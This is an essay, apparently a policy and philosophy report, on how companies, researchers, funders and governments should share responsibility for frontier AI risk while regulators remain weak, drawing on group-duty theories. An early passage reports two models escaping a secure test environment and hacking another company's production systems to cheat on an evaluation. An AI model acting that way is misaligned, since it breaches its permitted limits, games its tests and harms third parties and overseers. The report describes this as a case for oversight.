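# Who bears responsibility for frontier AI risk before competent institutions exist

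## The question, the actors and the institutions of late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. A small number of companies train these models, most of them in the United States and China. Managers at any one of these companies could privately make a decision that endangers people everywhere, including people in countries that have no say over it. As of December 2026, some governments can stop some of these companies, but no public body can stop all of them, and people disagree about how much that partial power matters. The practical question is how companies, researchers, funders and governments should divide the work of preventing serious harm until competent institutions exist.

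The harms at issue are mostly misuse and loss of control. Misuse includes help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that British officials suspect AI tools enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes a small case that came to light in July 2026. Two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking.

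Reckless competition also belongs on the list, as a cause that makes both misuse and loss of control more likely. A company that expects its rivals to release anyway has less reason to spend months on testing, and its managers can tell themselves that holding back would not prevent any harm.

### What it means to be responsible

Most philosophical writing on responsibility looks backward, to who caused a harm and who deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes a newer interest in forward-looking responsibility, which sets blame aside and concerns what an agent should do to remedy a harm and keep it from happening again. A lifeguard, for example, is responsible for helping swimmers in trouble even if she did nothing to cause it. The gravest harms from frontier AI have not happened, so this report relies mainly on the forward-looking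 sense. Blame still matters where past conduct affects who should act next, though philosophers disagree about how much it does. Some would give the job of removing a danger to whoever caused it, others to whoever is best able to remove it.

A moral duty is also different from a legal one. A company can owe the public careful testing even if no law requires it, so a company that broke no law may still have failed in its moral duty. A legal duty can exist without anyone being able to enforce it. Companies that sell general-purpose models in the European Union have had legal duties since August 2025, but Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later.

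Being responsible for an outcome is also different from being obliged to do one act. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Each company has until 31 December to hire an outside auditor, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company that signs the contract on time has kept its promise, whatever the auditor later finds. Someone responsible for an outcome, such as ensuring that a model never helps anyone build a weapon, has a more open-ended job. They have to choose the means, watch whether they work and try something else when they fail, and they can do all of this well and still miss the outcome through bad luck.

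Most rules for frontier AI in 2026 require specific actions, such as publishing, documenting, reporting and hiring. Officials can check actions far more easily than outcomes, which is a decent reason to write rules that way. However, a developer could take every required action and still release something dangerous.

### Who could act

Frontier AI companies train the models, know the most about them and can withhold them. Individual researchers build the models and can refuse work, raise the alarm or leave. Funders include investors, chip and cloud suppliers, philanthropies and public research agencies. They supply the money or computing power that makes frontier AI possible, or pay for safety work. Only national governments can compel the others.

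One organisation can hold several of these roles. Nvidia signed the Accord alongside companies that buy its chips. Google trains frontier models and rents out computing power. The British government tests models and pays for the testing. According to the Prime Minister, its latest budget put another £500 million into a package that covers frontier AI testing, cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

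A company or a state has a procedure for making decisions as a group, so others can address demands to it. Researchers as a class have no such procedure, and neither do the frontier companies or the world's governments taken together.

### Five tests for a competent institution

A competent institution, for present purposes, is a body able to control a given risk and answerable for how it does so. Five tests spell that out:

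- Knowledge: can the body find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, without taking the developer's word for it?
- Authority: does the law allow it to set binding limits, up to blocking a release or ordering a withdrawal?
- Enforcement: does it have the staff, the penalties and the speed to make an order stick?
- Reach: do its rules cover every developer able to create the hazard, including those abroad?
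- Accountability: can the people at risk see the rules, challenge a decision, and replace or overrule those who made it?

An institution can pass these tests to a greater or lesser degree, depending on the risk. A regulator might be able to police labels on synthetic video but be useless against an escaped agent. The accountability test matters even though a secret agency could in principle keep everyone safe, because nobody outside could tell whether the agency was using its power against the danger or against companies the government disliked.

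Few regulators of any kind would pass all five in full. The ratings here are rough judgements about catastrophic risk from frontier models.

| Arrangement | Status, early December 2026 | Knowledge | Authority | Enforcement | Reach | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Binding; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong inside the EU |
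| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Binding; SB 53 in force, RAISE due in January 2027 | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong inside each state |
| US pre-release framework | Voluntary; final since 1 August 2026; text secret | Partial | None | None | Weak | Weak |
| US export-control order of June 2026 | Over; both models back since 1 July | Unclear | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak |
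| White House Accord | Voluntary; deadlines 31 December and 31 January | Weak | None | None | Six companies | Weak |
| US-China dialogue | Talks only | None | None | None | Potentially wide | Weak |
| Manchester Compact | UK proposal for the G20 in 2027 | None yet | None yet | None yet | Potentially wide | None yet |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing competent oversight. It puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, the legal category that includes frontier AI. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these duties, which include keeping technical documentation on matters such as how the model was developed and handing it over on request. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, makes these requests. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have further duties.

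The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may also request that a provider withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks later, on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened complaint and whistleblower tools and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing.

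Staffing is the weak point. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counted 38 in the team that the EU presented that week. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain judged projected staffing and budgets inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk under Article 93 only after its evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a small staff limits how many models it can use that power on, as well as how many it can inspect.

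The Hugging Face break-in showed the same weakness. Yicai reporter 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, writes that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The complaint is a little unfair to the AI Office, because the new powers had not yet started, but an overseer that learns of an escape from the developer's own publicity is far from passing the knowledge test.

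The European Commission applies the rules to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, including American and Chinese firms with European customers. A developer that stayed out of the European market, or kept a model for its own research, could reasonably argue that the rules did not apply to it.

The delay to the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments pushed the high-risk rules, which concern uses such as medical devices, back to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

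### The United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that involved the federal government in testing frontier models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before release. The framework gives officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Measuring hacking ability is useful, but officials can learn little from it about biological weapons or whether a model will stay under control, so the framework earns only a partial mark for knowledge.

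On paper, the framework has no legal force. The law firm Alston & Bird stresses that the order gives no agency authority to impose licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements on AI models. Accountability is a worse problem. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August but has not published the text, the list of participating companies or the legal basis. Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, sued for the documents on 1 September. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still refusing to release them.

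On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a stronger tool. It invoked export controls, which restrict transfers of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) treats these events and the framework together as a licensing system in practice. The June withdrawal is the best result any government has on authority and enforcement, since it kept two leading models off the market for nearly three weeks without a new statute.

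The pre-release framework has a large gap because, as Allen describes it, it concerns only models whose developers keep their code private. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run and alter it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they are released, and that export controls help only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) adds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating such models.

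The September Accord adds promises about how companies govern themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, but Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer did not. By 31 December, each signatory is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire the external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The September text had no dates, so these are an improvement, but the company picks the auditor and writes the standards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented the Accord as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,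 Safety Promises* reports that the White House is weighing whether to make it binding.

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines for those that don't. Neither law lets state officials hold back a model because it is dangerous. The future of both laws is also uncertain. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in June that would set up a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, and Lathrop GPM, another firm, traces the same aim to a December 2025 executive order.

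### Agreements between states

No AI arrangement in force binds both the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement from the talks that included this agreement. The incident channel could help a great deal in an emergency, but it gives neither government a way to inspect the other's developers.

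Britain's proposal is broader and less advanced. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would have four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and humans should be able to notice failures and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

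For now the Compact is a request, in which Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with evaluation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has also put international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law. British regulators will therefore probably not gain binding powers over frontier models while the talks go on. According to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), the main obstacle is that the plan needs the United States and China on board.

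### Are competent institutions really missing?

AI already falls under ordinary law, and some people would reject the premise on that ground. Hacking with an AI agent is still hacking, and Trump's June order directed the Attorney General to prioritise such cases, as Latham & Watkins (2026) note. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into the platform X over sexualised images from its Grok tool, under a digital services law that makes no special case of frontier models. The prospect of a lawsuit also makes companies more careful in advance. But prosecution and damages follow the harm. They deter well when the defendant could pay and the victims could sue. A catastrophe that killed very large numbers of people would exceed any company's ability to pay, so the threat of damages weakens as the stakes rise.

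The claim that the United States has licensing in practice is harder to dismiss. Ropes & Gray (2026) call the order voluntary in form but point to the "significant institutional architecture" it sets up, including a government-managed pre-release review window. Allen goes further, arguing that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products. The order creates no licence, as Alston & Bird say, but any company that saw Anthropic's models withdrawn in June has good reason to treat a request from officials as an instruction. The arrangement lacks a public standard, a statute behind it and a clear route of appeal, which are most of what makes a licence fair and predictable. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, sees the order as an attempt to get round ordinary rulemaking and accountability. The June withdrawal shows that someone can stop a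 frontier company, though not that anyone can stop them all. Because the American government has this power over American companies, one can reasonably ask more of it.

Others think nothing in place is adequate. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) credits the June order with creating the basic structure of a workable regime but faults it for leaving participation optional. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to have legal power to block dangerous releases. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios expected critics to see his position as an attempt to lock in the company's lead.

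The most serious evidence on this side concerns knowledge, and it applies to companies as much as to governments. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November in which the leaders of the AI Security Institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers intend. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If that is right, even a regulator with unlimited staff and a perfect statute could not certify a much stronger model as safe, though it could refuse permission until somebody found a way to check. As of December 2026, only the European Commission and the US government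 come close to having that power, and neither has it over every developer.

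## Whether an unorganised group can have a duty

Because no public body can stop every frontier company, people often address the companies as a group ("the AI industry must slow down") or address everyone ("humanity must control AI"). Neither the industry nor humanity can hold a vote, sign a contract or change its mind, so it isn't obvious that these statements give anyone a duty. If they don't, a company's managers can agree that the industry should slow down and carry on as before, without contradicting themselves.

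Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether an unorganised group can have a duty, mostly using examples about drowning swimmers. Their views are easier to compare using a case closer to AI. Suppose that four AI companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, each plan to start training a much more powerful model next week. Testers need six months to work out how to check such models. If at least three companies wait, any company that goes ahead will have no close rival to race, and the shared risk will fall sharply. If only one or two wait, the risk will not change and the companies that waited will lose money. The four have no agreement, and no body can bind them.

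Alder cannot bring the risk down alone. Most philosophers accept that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, so Alder has no duty to bring it down. Perhaps the four have that duty together. Either way, Alder's managers need to know what to do now.

### Strangers in a subway car

Virginia Held's 1970 paper "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" is the usual starting point. Held imagines seven strangers in a subway car. One of them pushes the smallest to the floor, then beats and strangles him over several minutes while the other five watch. None of the five could subdue the attacker alone, but two or more almost certainly could, without serious injury to themselves.

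Held thinks the five are responsible together for the death, because any reasonable person would want the attack to stop and it is plain that someone must restrain the attacker. It hardly matters who takes the arms and who takes the legs. Where the right action is less obvious, Held makes the weaker claim that the strangers may be responsible for failing to form a group that could decide what to do.

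The modest conclusion fits AI companies better. A delay is expensive, managers disagree about how serious the danger is and how long to wait, and who goes first matters a great deal. It is not immediately obvious what each of the four companies should do, unlike in the passengers' case. But their managers can talk to each other, and Held would consider them responsible if they never tried.

### The argument that only an agent can bear a duty

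The main objection to Held is that five passengers are five agents, and there is no sixth agent for the duty to belong to. The philosopher Stephanie Collins has developed this objection further than most. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, puts it in three steps:

1. A group that is not itself an agent cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have an obligation.
3. So a group that is not itself an agent cannot have an obligation.

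Collins defends the claim about decisions by going through the ways such a group might seem to decide. Suppose all four boards privately vote to wait. Each board has then made its own decision, and the group has not made a fifth. The boards might instead persuade one another to wait, but each would still have the final say over its own company. Or they might exchange conditional promises, with Alder offering to wait if two others do and the others making similar offers. Collins compares this to a driver who decides to turn left if the car ahead turns left. The turn depends on what both drivers decide, but nobody would say they had decided as a group.

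An obligation is supposed to guide action, and it can only guide something that makes choices. Collins uses the ability to decide how to respond to explain why people make demands of adults, companies and states but not of infants or volcanoes. Collins adds that someone with a good excuse for breaking a duty may still owe an apology or compensation. A creature that cannot decide owes nothing similar, which suggests that it never had the duty.

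Collins does think that unorganised groups have abilities. A mob can storm the Capitol, and humanity can make the planet uninhabitable. On Collins's definition, a group can produce an outcome if each member can do part of a pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce it. By that test, the four companies can reduce the risk. As Collins notes, Holly Lawford-Smith (2015) denies that such groups have either abilities or obligations. Lawford-Smith holds that an obligation over an outcome requires control over it, and accepts the awkward consequence that we may not call a harm "avoidable" if no agent controlled it. That is hard to believe of the four companies. If they all raced and a disaster followed, people would be right to say that the four could have prevented it, which is consistent with Collins's view.

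Collins aims the argument at very large groups, such as humanity or carbon emitters, and allows that joint obligations may be more plausible between two people. This limits how well the argument applies to four companies, a group much closer in size to a pair than to humanity.

### What Collins puts in place of a group duty

Collins (2013) argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* that individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming a collective, which acquires the duty to act once it exists. Individuals can therefore have duties even if nobody can yet have the duty to bring the risk down. Alder should therefore work towards a joint body that could set a common start date for training, and that body would have a duty to order the delay.

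Founding a body is often more than the situation needs, since strangers on a beach can form a human chain without electing a chair. Collins's later book *Group Duties* covers such cases too. In its opening chapter, *The Tripartite Model* (2019), Collins sorts every group into one of three kinds:

- A **collective** has a procedure for making decisions as a group, which it runs more or less rationally and which can take account of moral considerations. The members commit themselves, at least tacitly, to abide by the results. They have some input, and they act for the group when they carry out its decisions. Britain is a collective, and so are three friends at the beach who settle on lunch by talking it over.
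- A **coalition** has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and are disposed to work with each other towards it. Environmentalists are a coalition.
- A **combination** is any other set of agents, such as the people in a pub.

Only collectives can have duties of their own. Each member of a collective with a duty has a "membership duty" to use its role so that the collective does what it should. In the other two kinds of group, each member may have a "coordination duty". Gendreau (2020) explains in a review of *Group Duties* that, if no other group is better able to meet the moral demand, this duty requires each member to respond to the others with the aim of producing the outcome or forming a collective that will. This includes influencing the others to see and follow the reasons they have. If acting alone would be pointless, the member must do what it can, without unreasonable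 sacrifice, to show that it will do its part if the others do theirs.

For Alder, that would probably mean publicly offering to wait six months if at least two of the other three commit to the same. Alder would lose little if nobody accepted, but the offer would also achieve little unless the others believed it. Brian Carey, in a summary published by University College Dublin, asks what should count as a credible commitment to collectivise. Between commercial rivals, such a commitment would presumably have to include some way for outsiders to check that training had not started.

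The difference between a coalition and a combination affects how boldly Alder should act. Members of a coalition may act on the presumption that the others will do their part in the best joint plan, whereas members of a combination have to do the best they can given what they expect the others to do. If all four companies openly shared the goal of avoiding a catastrophe and were ready to work together on it, Alder could simply announce its delay on Monday and expect the others to delay too.

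The members of a coalition must share exactly the same goal. *The Tripartite Model* gives the example of two tennis players who each want to win their match, so their goals are incompatible. Bankers are likewise not a coalition if each wants only their own bank to survive. Several frontier companies have said that a careful developer should be at the front. If each means that it should be at the front itself, they want different outcomes. Four such companies form a combination rather than a coalition, and Alder has to plan around what its rivals will probably do.

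### Group duties without a group agent

Several philosophers think Collins gives up on group duties too quickly. In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson attacks Collins's argument from the 2019 book, which was roughly that fulfilling a duty earns moral praise, praise requires acting for the right reasons, and acting for the right reasons requires a decision. Björnsson describes a poor woman who never considers keeping a wallet that a stranger has left on the next seat. She does her duty and deserves credit, but she doesn't seem to have decided anything. Collins could stretch "decision" to cover her, but then strangers who spontaneously form a human chain to reach a swimmer may well have also decided something as a group.

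In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, Collins answers that the woman earns praise only if earlier decisions shaped her character. Collins later conceded that the appeal to praise was contestable and replaced it with the argument from demands and guidance set out above. That argument is better, and the wallet example is a weaker objection to it.

Björnsson also asks why a group must already have a decision procedure to bear a duty. The strangers on the beach could set one up in seconds if one of them made a suggestion and the rest agreed, while a parliament with elaborate procedures can take years to decide anything. Collins replies that a group must already be able to decide, and that being able to become such a group is not enough. The reply is consistent, but it gives Alder's managers little help, because they have to start talking to their rivals whether the four can already decide as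 a group or could only become able to.

On Björnsson's rival definition, a group is obliged to do something if doing it is morally important and it would reliably come about, in a normal way, if the members cared as much as morality can demand of them. So if proper concern for the people at risk would lead at least three of the boards to wait, the four have a duty to bring the risk down, however little the boards actually care. This is attractive, because indifference shouldn't remove a duty. It also means that "the AI industry must slow down" could be literally true.

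It is hard to say whether proper concern would lead them to wait. A manager might care a great deal about the danger and sincerely believe that the world is safer if careful companies stay ahead of careless ones. If enough managers could reasonably believe that, caring more would not produce a delay, and on Björnsson's definition the four would have no duty to delay. Much of the disagreement about slowing down is over whether this belief is true, which no theory of group duties can settle.

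In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher (2020) thinks Collins asks the wrong question. Her main example is a trail ride on which one rider fell. Schwenkenbecher went to help the rider while another friend held the horses. By Collins's criteria, Schwenkenbecher argues, the two helpers would be a coalition if they only exchanged glances and a collective if one gave instructions. It seems odd that their duties should depend on that. Collins answers that a collective needs a shared commitment to a procedure, whether or not anyone speaks.

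For Schwenkenbecher, whether agents have a joint duty depends on what they can know. They have one when each has reason to think the joint option best and to take steps towards it, usually because cooperation is normal in that setting or because the others have shown some willingness. The people involved hold the duty jointly, so no extra agent is needed. Competing companies expect competition from one another, unlike friends out riding, who expect help. Alder might therefore have no joint duty with Birch and Cedar at nine o'clock on Monday, but have one by the afternoon if both have answered the phone and sounded willing.

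Bill Wringe argues that even the global community can have obligations, and that these give individuals their duties to coordinate. Collins explains the individual duties by the value of the outcome and the group's ability to produce it, without any group duty. Wringe appeals to how people feel after a failure, when they think "we messed up" and not merely that each of them did. According to Collins, Wringe also suggests that anything that can perform a duty fairly reliably, and not by fluke, can bear it. Collins objects that a gentle dog, or a table placed where nobody will trip over it, would pass that test. The objection seems right, but the sense of joint failure is harder to explain away, and Collins grants that some critical attitudes towards a group might be fitting even if the group had no duty.

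### Persuading the others

Making an offer and waiting for replies may not be enough. Hindriks (2019), in *The Duty to Join Forces*, argues that when nobody can prevent a harm alone, each person often has a duty to approach others, convince them to contribute, then act with them. Alder's chief executive would have to call the other three and make the case. Lawford-Smith likewise expects people to persuade others as well as signal their own willingness, and to make the first move once enough of them have done so.

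Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, holds that people are obliged to contribute to a joint outcome only if the prospect of success is good enough and they can raise its probability to an appropriate extent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the other three companies waits with probability *p*, independently of the rest. Alder's own delay makes the difference only if exactly two of them wait, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is less than 3% if *p* is 10%, and 37.5% if *p* is 50%. If *p* is 90%, it falls to about 24%, because all three will probably wait and Alder's delay won't be needed.

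The 3% figure gives a board a respectable reason not to wait alone, but it treats the other companies' behaviour as fixed, and persuasion is meant to change that behaviour. Suppose Alder commits to waiting, and this raises *p* from 10% to 50%. The chance that at least three companies wait then rises from about 3% to 50%. A real company would make its commitment conditional, so the calculation would be more complicated. Still, a company has a much better excuse for not waiting if it has tried to improve the odds.

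Collins's duty to collectivise applies to agents who are in a position to help. Kahn gives a similar duty to those whose separate acts add up to a harm, because they will otherwise go on helping to create it. This argument is especially relevant to AI companies. A bystander can reasonably step back when someone better placed to help arrives, but Alder is helping to create the danger, so it cannot discharge its duty just by saying that governments would handle the problem better.

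### Monday morning

Here is what each view implies for Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood if none of them yet knows what the others intend. All four companies are in the same position, so each has the same task.

| View | Do the four have a duty together? | Alder's task on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Held | They may share responsibility if they fail to organise | Help the four to organise |
| Collins | Not unless they form a collective | Offer to wait if two others will, or work towards a joint body |
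| Lawford-Smith | No | Signal willingness, persuade, and be ready to make the first move |
| Hindriks | Each has a duty to join forces | Approach the other three and try to convince them |
| Schwenkenbecher | Yes, once the evidence makes joint delay each company's best option | Find out who is willing, then do its share |
| Björnsson | Yes, if proper concern would reliably produce a delay | Whatever proper concern would lead it to do, which surely includes talking to the others |
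| Wringe | Yes | Coordinate, because the group's duty requires it |

Most of this disagreement is about wording. On every view, Alder should contact its rivals before training starts rather than just wait to see what happens. If two others commit to delaying, every view also implies that Alder should normally delay too, since its delay would then make the difference.

Björnsson and Collins disagree about cases where the other members of the group would refuse to act. Björnsson imagines three people who could save a swimmer only by acting together, two of whom would refuse whatever the third did. Björnsson thinks the three still have a duty to save the swimmer, though the willing one has no duty to signal. Collins thinks she should still signal if doing so were no burden, so that the other two know the failure is theirs alone. If Birch and Cedar also refused whatever Alder did, Alder might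 still owe the public a statement that it had been willing, on Collins's view. That difference is small in practice, but the two views differ more in what critics could say afterwards. Critics who accept Björnsson's account could say that the four companies failed in a duty as a group, while those who accept Collins's could only list what each company failed to do.

Collins and Schwenkenbecher also disagree about when Alder may move first on the presumption that its rivals will cooperate. Collins would allow this only if the four already form a coalition with the right goal. For Schwenkenbecher, evidence of willingness can be enough, whatever kind of group they are. Suppose that Birch's chief executive has said privately that she would wait, but has never committed Birch to a common aim. Schwenkenbecher could count her statement as a reason for Alder to start acting on the joint plan. On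 Collins's view, Alder should treat it as a forecast of what Birch will do, and weigh it against the consequences of being wrong.

If Birch, Cedar and Dogwood have all agreed to wait, Alder is no longer needed. Collins discusses a rescue that needs only two of the three people present, and says the third should stay out of the way. But Alder would not get in the way by waiting too, and the other three could fairly complain if it kept its revenue while they gave up theirs. Their complaint is about how to share a burden, a question that arises once it is clear that someone has a duty to bear it.

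### A company, a trade body, the industry and humanity

A single company is a collective in Collins's sense, since it has a decision procedure and can take moral considerations into account, even if it often ignores them. Some sceptics would deny that even a company can have duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max Weber argued that groups cannot think or form intentions, and H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948. One standard reply is that a club or a nation stays the same group while its members change, so claims about the group cannot just be claims about particular people. Likewise, if Alder publicly promises to wait and then replaces its whole board, the promise still binds Alder, and the new directors have to use their positions to keep it.

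The Frontier Model Forum is a trade body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It has a board and staff, so it too is a collective and can have its own duties, such as convening its members or publishing what it learns. But its members have not given it control over when they train or release models, so it cannot have a duty to make them wait. Gendreau worries that Collins does not make clear how much a member must know about a group's procedure to count as committed to it. It is similarly unclear whether a company that joins a trade body mainly to attend meetings counts as committed to that body's procedure.

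On safety, the industry as a whole is a combination, because each company's goal is partly its own success, but it may be a coalition for other purposes. *The Tripartite Model* counts the oil lobby as a coalition because its members share the goal of oil-friendly policy, and AI companies that lobby together for light regulation would qualify too. Companies can also become a collective without founding an organisation, as in Collins's example of corporations that fix prices. So when managers say that competitors cannot coordinate on safety, it is fair to ask whether they coordinate on anything else.

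Humanity is a combination of more than eight billion people. Collins imagines a giant loudspeaker that orders everyone to halt climate change. Nobody who heard the order could act on it as it stands, because the task is far beyond any one person. "Humanity must control AI" has the same problem. It may also fail the test of ability, because if the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute are right about the lack of known methods, no pattern of behaviour now available would reliably secure control of a much stronger model. Humanity could still reliably avoid the danger if nobody built such a model. Wringe would still allow a duty at this scale. Schwenkenbecher, quoted by Collins, says ordinary citizens' obligations over such problems are often collective only in a "very weak sense".

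Most people belong to a state, however, and a state can make decisions. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins argues that powerful and wealthy states have duties as groups, and that their citizens have membership duties as a result. An American or Chinese citizen can do very little to control AI as one human among billions, but she can press her government to restrain the companies it already has power over.

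## Principles for dividing responsibility

Companies, researchers, funders and governments can all accept that they must help reduce the risk from frontier AI and still disagree about how much each must do. Birch, Cedar and Dogwood could complain that Alder kept its revenue while they waited, but they would need some idea of a fair share to say what Alder owed them.

Philosophers have worked out most of the candidate rules for dividing responsibility while writing about climate change and global poverty. The contribution principle assigns the burden to those who create the risk, the benefit principle to those who gain from it, and the capacity principle to those best able to reduce it. The burden might be money, lost revenue, staff time or someone's career.

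### Those who create the risk

The contribution principle is best known as "polluter pays". It holds that a factory that poisons a river should clean it up or compensate the people downstream. The political philosopher David Miller (2008) gives two reasons for the principle in *Global Justice and Climate Change*. The prospect of paying discourages pollution, and people who take credit for the good they do should also answer for the damage. Both reasons apply to AI. A company that had to pay for the danger its models create would try to create less of it, and it would have little ground to object, since it chose to build them.

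*Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (Caney, 2010) classes "polluter pays" as a backward-looking principle. The worst harm from AI has not happened, so a usable version has to concern risk. One option is to assign each agent responsibility in proportion to the expected harm it adds, which is the increase in the probability of a harm multiplied by the size of that harm. If Alder's new model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people, Alder has added 1,000 expected deaths. Nobody can measure this well, but on this definition Alder owes something before anything goes wrong, and it owes just as much if the accident never happens.

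Each agent's contribution is harder to measure when several act at once. Suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, are about to train equally dangerous models on chips that only one firm can supply, and that the first such model creates all the risk. If either company stopped, the other would go ahead, so neither company's decision makes a difference on its own. If we measure contributions by the difference each agent makes, the two companies create none of the risk and the chip supplier creates all of it.

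The Shapley value, a standard tool in economics, avoids giving the companies zero. It assigns each party the average difference it makes by joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders, and the risk appears once the supplier and at least one company have joined. The supplier's joining creates the risk in four of those orders and each company's in one, so the supplier's share of responsibility is two-thirds and each company's is one-sixth. I suspect few people would accept that division, because the companies decide what to build and the supplier sells a product with many harmless uses. An agent's share of responsibility seems to depend on what it knew and chose as well as on what it caused.

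It seems that a polluter who had reason to think that emissions *might* warm the climate should pay less than one who knew that they did, but Caney finds no obvious answer to how much less. Frontier AI companies are in a similar position, because they know that they might cause a catastrophe but not that they will. They can't claim that the possibility never occurred to them, because some of their executives have publicly warned about it.

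A more serious problem is that the contribution principle sometimes leaves nobody to bear the burden. Caney identifies three gaps in the climate case. Some polluters are dead, some warming may have natural causes, and some polluters are so poor that paying would push them below a decent standard of living. In the AI case, a company might publish the weights of a dangerous model and then go bankrupt. The contribution principle alone would assign all the responsibility to that company because it created the risk, even though it cannot recall the weights, has no money, and will soon cease to exist. The people at risk would still need protection, just as people facing a flood do whether or not humans caused it.

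### Those who gain

Caney also gives a good example in support of the benefit principle. A person treads on a certain spot and harms people on the other side of the world, which nobody could have known would happen. It would be unfair to make her pay, but if she also profited from treading there, her complaint is much weaker. Caney concludes that polluters who were excusably ignorant should still pay, up to the amount they gained.

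Under the benefit principle, an AI researcher who published a training method years ago could owe something if it made her rich, even if she had no reason to foresee where it would lead. The principle also covers investors, who may never have trained a model but stand to receive much of the profit.

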